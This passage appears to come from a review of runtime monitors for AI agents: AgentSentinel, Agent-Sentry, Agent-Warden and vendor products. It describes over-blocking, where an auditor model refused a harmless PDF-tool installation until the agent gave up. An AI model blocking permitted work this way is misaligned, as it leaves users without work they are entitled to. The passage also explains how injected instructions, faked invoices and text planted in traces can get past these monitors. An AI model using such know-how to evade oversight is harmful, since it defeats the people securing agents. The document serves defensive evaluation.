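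The scoring can undercount both kinds of error. If AgentSentinel refused a harmless operation before letting a malicious one through, the run counts as a false alarm, so the true number of missed attacks may be higher than 10. If it refused a harmless operation but the agent still finished the task, the run counts as a success, so the results leave out some interruptions.

AgentSentinel's 58 successful defences may also include attacks that would have failed without it. Only 53 of the 60 attacks worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it had no defence, so at least five of the 58 were in scenarios where the attack had failed without AgentSentinel, though a second run might have gone differently.

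### False alarms, delay and cost

Most of the false alarms involved software installation. In one task, the agent needed a tool to extract text from a PDF, but the GPT-4o auditor blocked the installation because it required administrator rights. The agent then tried to download the source code and build the tool itself, but the auditor blocked that too, and the agent gave up. Sophos's rules treated Codex's attempts to install Python in much the same way, but they had no information about the user's request, while the auditor did.

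Every scenario in BadComputerUse contains an attack, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often AgentSentinel would interrupt ordinary work. That rate matters more in an office, where nearly all tasks are harmless. Even with the best result, no false alarms in 60 scenarios with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval. At that rate, AgentSentinel would wrongly block 60 tasks a day in an office that gave its agents 1,000 harmless tasks daily.

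With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 60 scenarios took 525 tool calls and led to 4,990 halted operations. Fixed rules settled 56 per cent of these and the cache 14 per cent, which left 1,495 for the language model, or about 2.8 queries per tool call. AgentSentinel therefore still relies on patterns written in advance, both to choose what to halt and to decide most cases without querying the model. Hu and colleagues couldn't time the checks accurately because network delays varied too much, and they don't report a monetary cost. At the same rate of queries, an agent that makes 100 tool calls on a long job would need about 280 extra queries.

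### What the misses mean over repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt gets past the defence with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)^n

The value of m should be the share of missed attacks, 4.2 per cent. Using the 20.4 per cent of runs without a successful defence would be wrong, because most of those were false alarms or failed tasks. With m at 4.2 per cent, the chance of at least one successful attack is 35 per cent after ten attempts and 88 per cent after 50. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, where 2 of 60 attacks were missed, the chance is 29 per cent after ten attempts.

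The independence assumption is doubtful, because the misses look systematic. The Claude auditors missed attacks when the malicious step ran in a process too many generations below the agent for the tracer to halt it. Both GPT auditors missed an operation that hid the command history. An attack that gets through for such a reason will probably get through every time, and repeating an attack that the auditor reliably blocks won't make it more likely to succeed.

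Suppose that two of the 60 scenarios always work against the Claude 3.7 auditor and the others never do. An attacker who kept repeating a blocked scenario would never succeed, but one who tried ten different scenarios chosen at random from the 60 would have a 31 per cent chance of including at least one that works.

### Learning from legitimate runs: Agent-Sentry

AgentSentinel sends nearly a third of the operations it halts to a language model for review. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) is designed to leave far fewer decisions to a model by learning what an agent's legitimate runs look like. It is for agents with one job and a fixed list of tools, such as an email or banking assistant.

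Agent-Sentry records where each detail in a tool call came from. The recipient of a payment, for example, might come from the user's prompt, a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or an untrusted one such as an incoming email. A classifier trained on earlier runs converts these origins and the order of the tool calls into 17 numbers and estimates the probability that the call is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above.

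For calls in between, AgentSentinel checks whether sensitive values such as account numbers have appeared in legitimate runs and come from a trusted source in the current run. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the call with the user's prompt.

One case in the benchmark resembles the contract example. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email a contact named Lily White. In another, the user wants only to delete a calendar event, but injected text tells the agent to email her. A list of permitted addresses would have to include her for the legitimate tasks, which would also let the attack through. Agent-Sentry blocks the call because her address came from an untrusted source this time and the language model finds nothing in the prompt about sending an email.

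On the benchmark that Sequeira and colleagues built, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8 per cent of attacks and allowed 96.4 per cent of harmless runs. Each language model query took about 1.2 seconds, but only 3.1 per cent of decisions required one, so the average delay was under a tenth of a second per run. At that speed, AgentSentinel's 2.8 queries per tool call would add about 3.4 seconds to each call, although the two systems used different models and hardware.

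Agent-Sentry did much worse on unfamiliar work. When Sequeira and colleagues trained it on their own benchmark and tested it on the original tasks from two older ones, it still blocked 90.9 per cent of attacks but allowed only 64.4 per cent of harmless runs. The paper's abstract gives better figures for the older benchmarks, 94.3 and 95.1 per cent, but those come from a version whose rules the researchers had fitted to the runs they tested it on. When they held back some runs for testing, that version blocked 93.2 per cent of attacks and allowed 87.1 per cent of harmless runs.

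The drop is to be expected because agents are nondeterministic, and legitimate runs of a new task may take routes that no earlier run took. A coding agent would probably be even harder to check, because most of its tool calls go to the command shell and Agent-Sentry doesn't observe what a command does once it starts.

### Following files through the kernel: Agent-Warden

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address a different gap. An agent can write a file that an unrelated program reads later, and a record of the agent's own tool calls won't connect the two events. Agent-Warden makes the connection in the Linux kernel by giving the agent's process a mark and passing it on:

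- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- A file receives the mark when a marked process writes to it, and keeps it if someone renames the file.
- A process receives the mark when it reads a marked file.
- When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

In each case, if something passes from i to j, the new mark of j is (mark of j) OR (mark of i), so this rule can spread a mark but never remove one.

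In the researchers' test, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an independent monitoring script later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an AI application reports about itself, could not trace the activity past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of four set-ups, and slowed the test workloads by an average of 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. The researchers had scripted the scenario and knew what chain to expect, so the test shows that the tracking works as intended, but not how useful it would be against a real attack.

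Marks may also spread too widely. If the agent writes to a file that many programs read, all of those programs are marked, and an analyst could soon have to consider much of the machine.

| System | What it can see | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSentinel | The conversation, and the processes, files and connections under the agent | Halts sensitive operations, then resumes or terminates them |
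| Agent-Sentry | The user's prompt, the tool calls and the reported source of each detail | Blocks tool calls |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and ordinary files, including those of unrelated programs | Records links but doesn't block anything |

Agent-Warden would treat Monday's and Tuesday's runs alike, because it has no access to the request. It doesn't record network destinations either, so an analyst would need another log to find out where a marked file went. It would be most useful as an addition to a system like AgentSentinel, whose tracer follows only the agent's descendant processes.

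### Commercial products and the lack of independent tests

Security companies now sell products that make similar connections. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, which it says links the user's prompt to the agent's tool calls and to every system action that follows. CrowdStrike also announced a service, not yet launched at the time, in which its analysts will assess an agent's intent.

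Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* describes a rival product whose "intent drift detection" feature flags differences between what an agent was asked to do and what it did. SentinelOne says the product can stop one agent mid-action while the rest of the workflow continues.

These are the vendors' own claims, and neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. No independent tests of the agent features seem to have appeared by early October 2026. AV-Comparatives, a testing lab, certified nine products in its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), but the test covers multi-stage attacks in general, so certification is weak evidence of how well a product assesses an agent's intent. According to SecurityBrief UK, the testing company NSS Labs has called for independent, adversarial tests of AI security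 products.

Such tests may follow soon. In early September, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO, 2026) reported that it had approved guidelines for testing products that protect agents. The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) advises testers to confirm that each attack works without the product, and not to credit the product when the model refuses on its own. It also recommends including harmless workflows and, where an agent's behaviour varies enough to affect the result, repeating runs and reporting the spread of outcomes.

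AgentSentinel's evaluation meets only some of these standards. Hu and colleagues ran the attacks without a defence, but they included no attack-free tasks and appear to have run each scenario only once per model.

### Objections to judging intent

A user's request is often too vague to judge an agent's actions against. If a user asks an agent to "analyze the financial data", nearly every file in the finance department could be relevant, so a hijacked agent that opened the payroll would seem to be doing its job. Sequeira and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, from their system's scope. After requests like these, a strict judge would block a lot of ordinary work, while a lenient one would let an attacker do more. The system could ask the user what they meant, but people who approve more than nine in ten permission prompts may not consider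 the question carefully.

Even when a request is clear, the agent may have to get an important detail from a document. Agent-Sentry's language model looks for instructions in files that should contain only information. Sequeira and colleagues accept that this won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks genuine and contains the attacker's account number. The user asked the agent to pay the invoice, so the payment matches the request. If an intruder types the request, all the agent's actions match it, and only limits such as a sandbox would help.

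An attacker can also try to deceive AgentSentinel itself. Hu and colleagues tested five such attacks with each of the four models. Some planted text that might end up in the task summary or the system trace, and another tried to exploit approvals left over from an earlier task. AgentSentinel stopped 17 of the 20 attempts. All three failures involved GPT models, and in each case a language model had misread the situation. The tracer helped by keeping most untrusted text, such as the contents of files, away from the auditor. However, the system's own designers made all 20 attempts, and a determined attacker could test it harder.

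The judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. With a carefully tuned prompt, Agent-Sentry's language model alone did nearly as well as the full system, blocking 95.4 per cent of attacks and allowing 98.0 per cent of harmless runs. With an untuned prompt, it blocked 75.5 per cent of attacks and allowed 82.0 per cent of harmless runs. Sequeira and colleagues therefore use it only for the few cases that the other layers can't decide. But those layers rely on the agent's model to identify where each detail came from, and an attacker may have influenced that model. Agent-Sentry checks some of these attributions against the original text.

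Privacy is a separate objection that applies even if the judgement is always right. A command line rarely reveals much about the person who ran it, but a request to an agent may mention an illness, a legal dispute or a complaint about a manager. In March, CrowdStrike (2026) announced real-time inspection of prompts in desktop programs including ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor. SentinelOne's product sends every agent event to a central store, where the customer's security team can keep and search it, and such a store would also be valuable to an intruder.

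A company could reduce the risk by using the prompt only for the check and deleting it when the task ends, since the auditor needs it only while the agent is working. But investigators would lose much of the context they need later. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, so even a company that kept prompts for a week would have lost the earliest ones.
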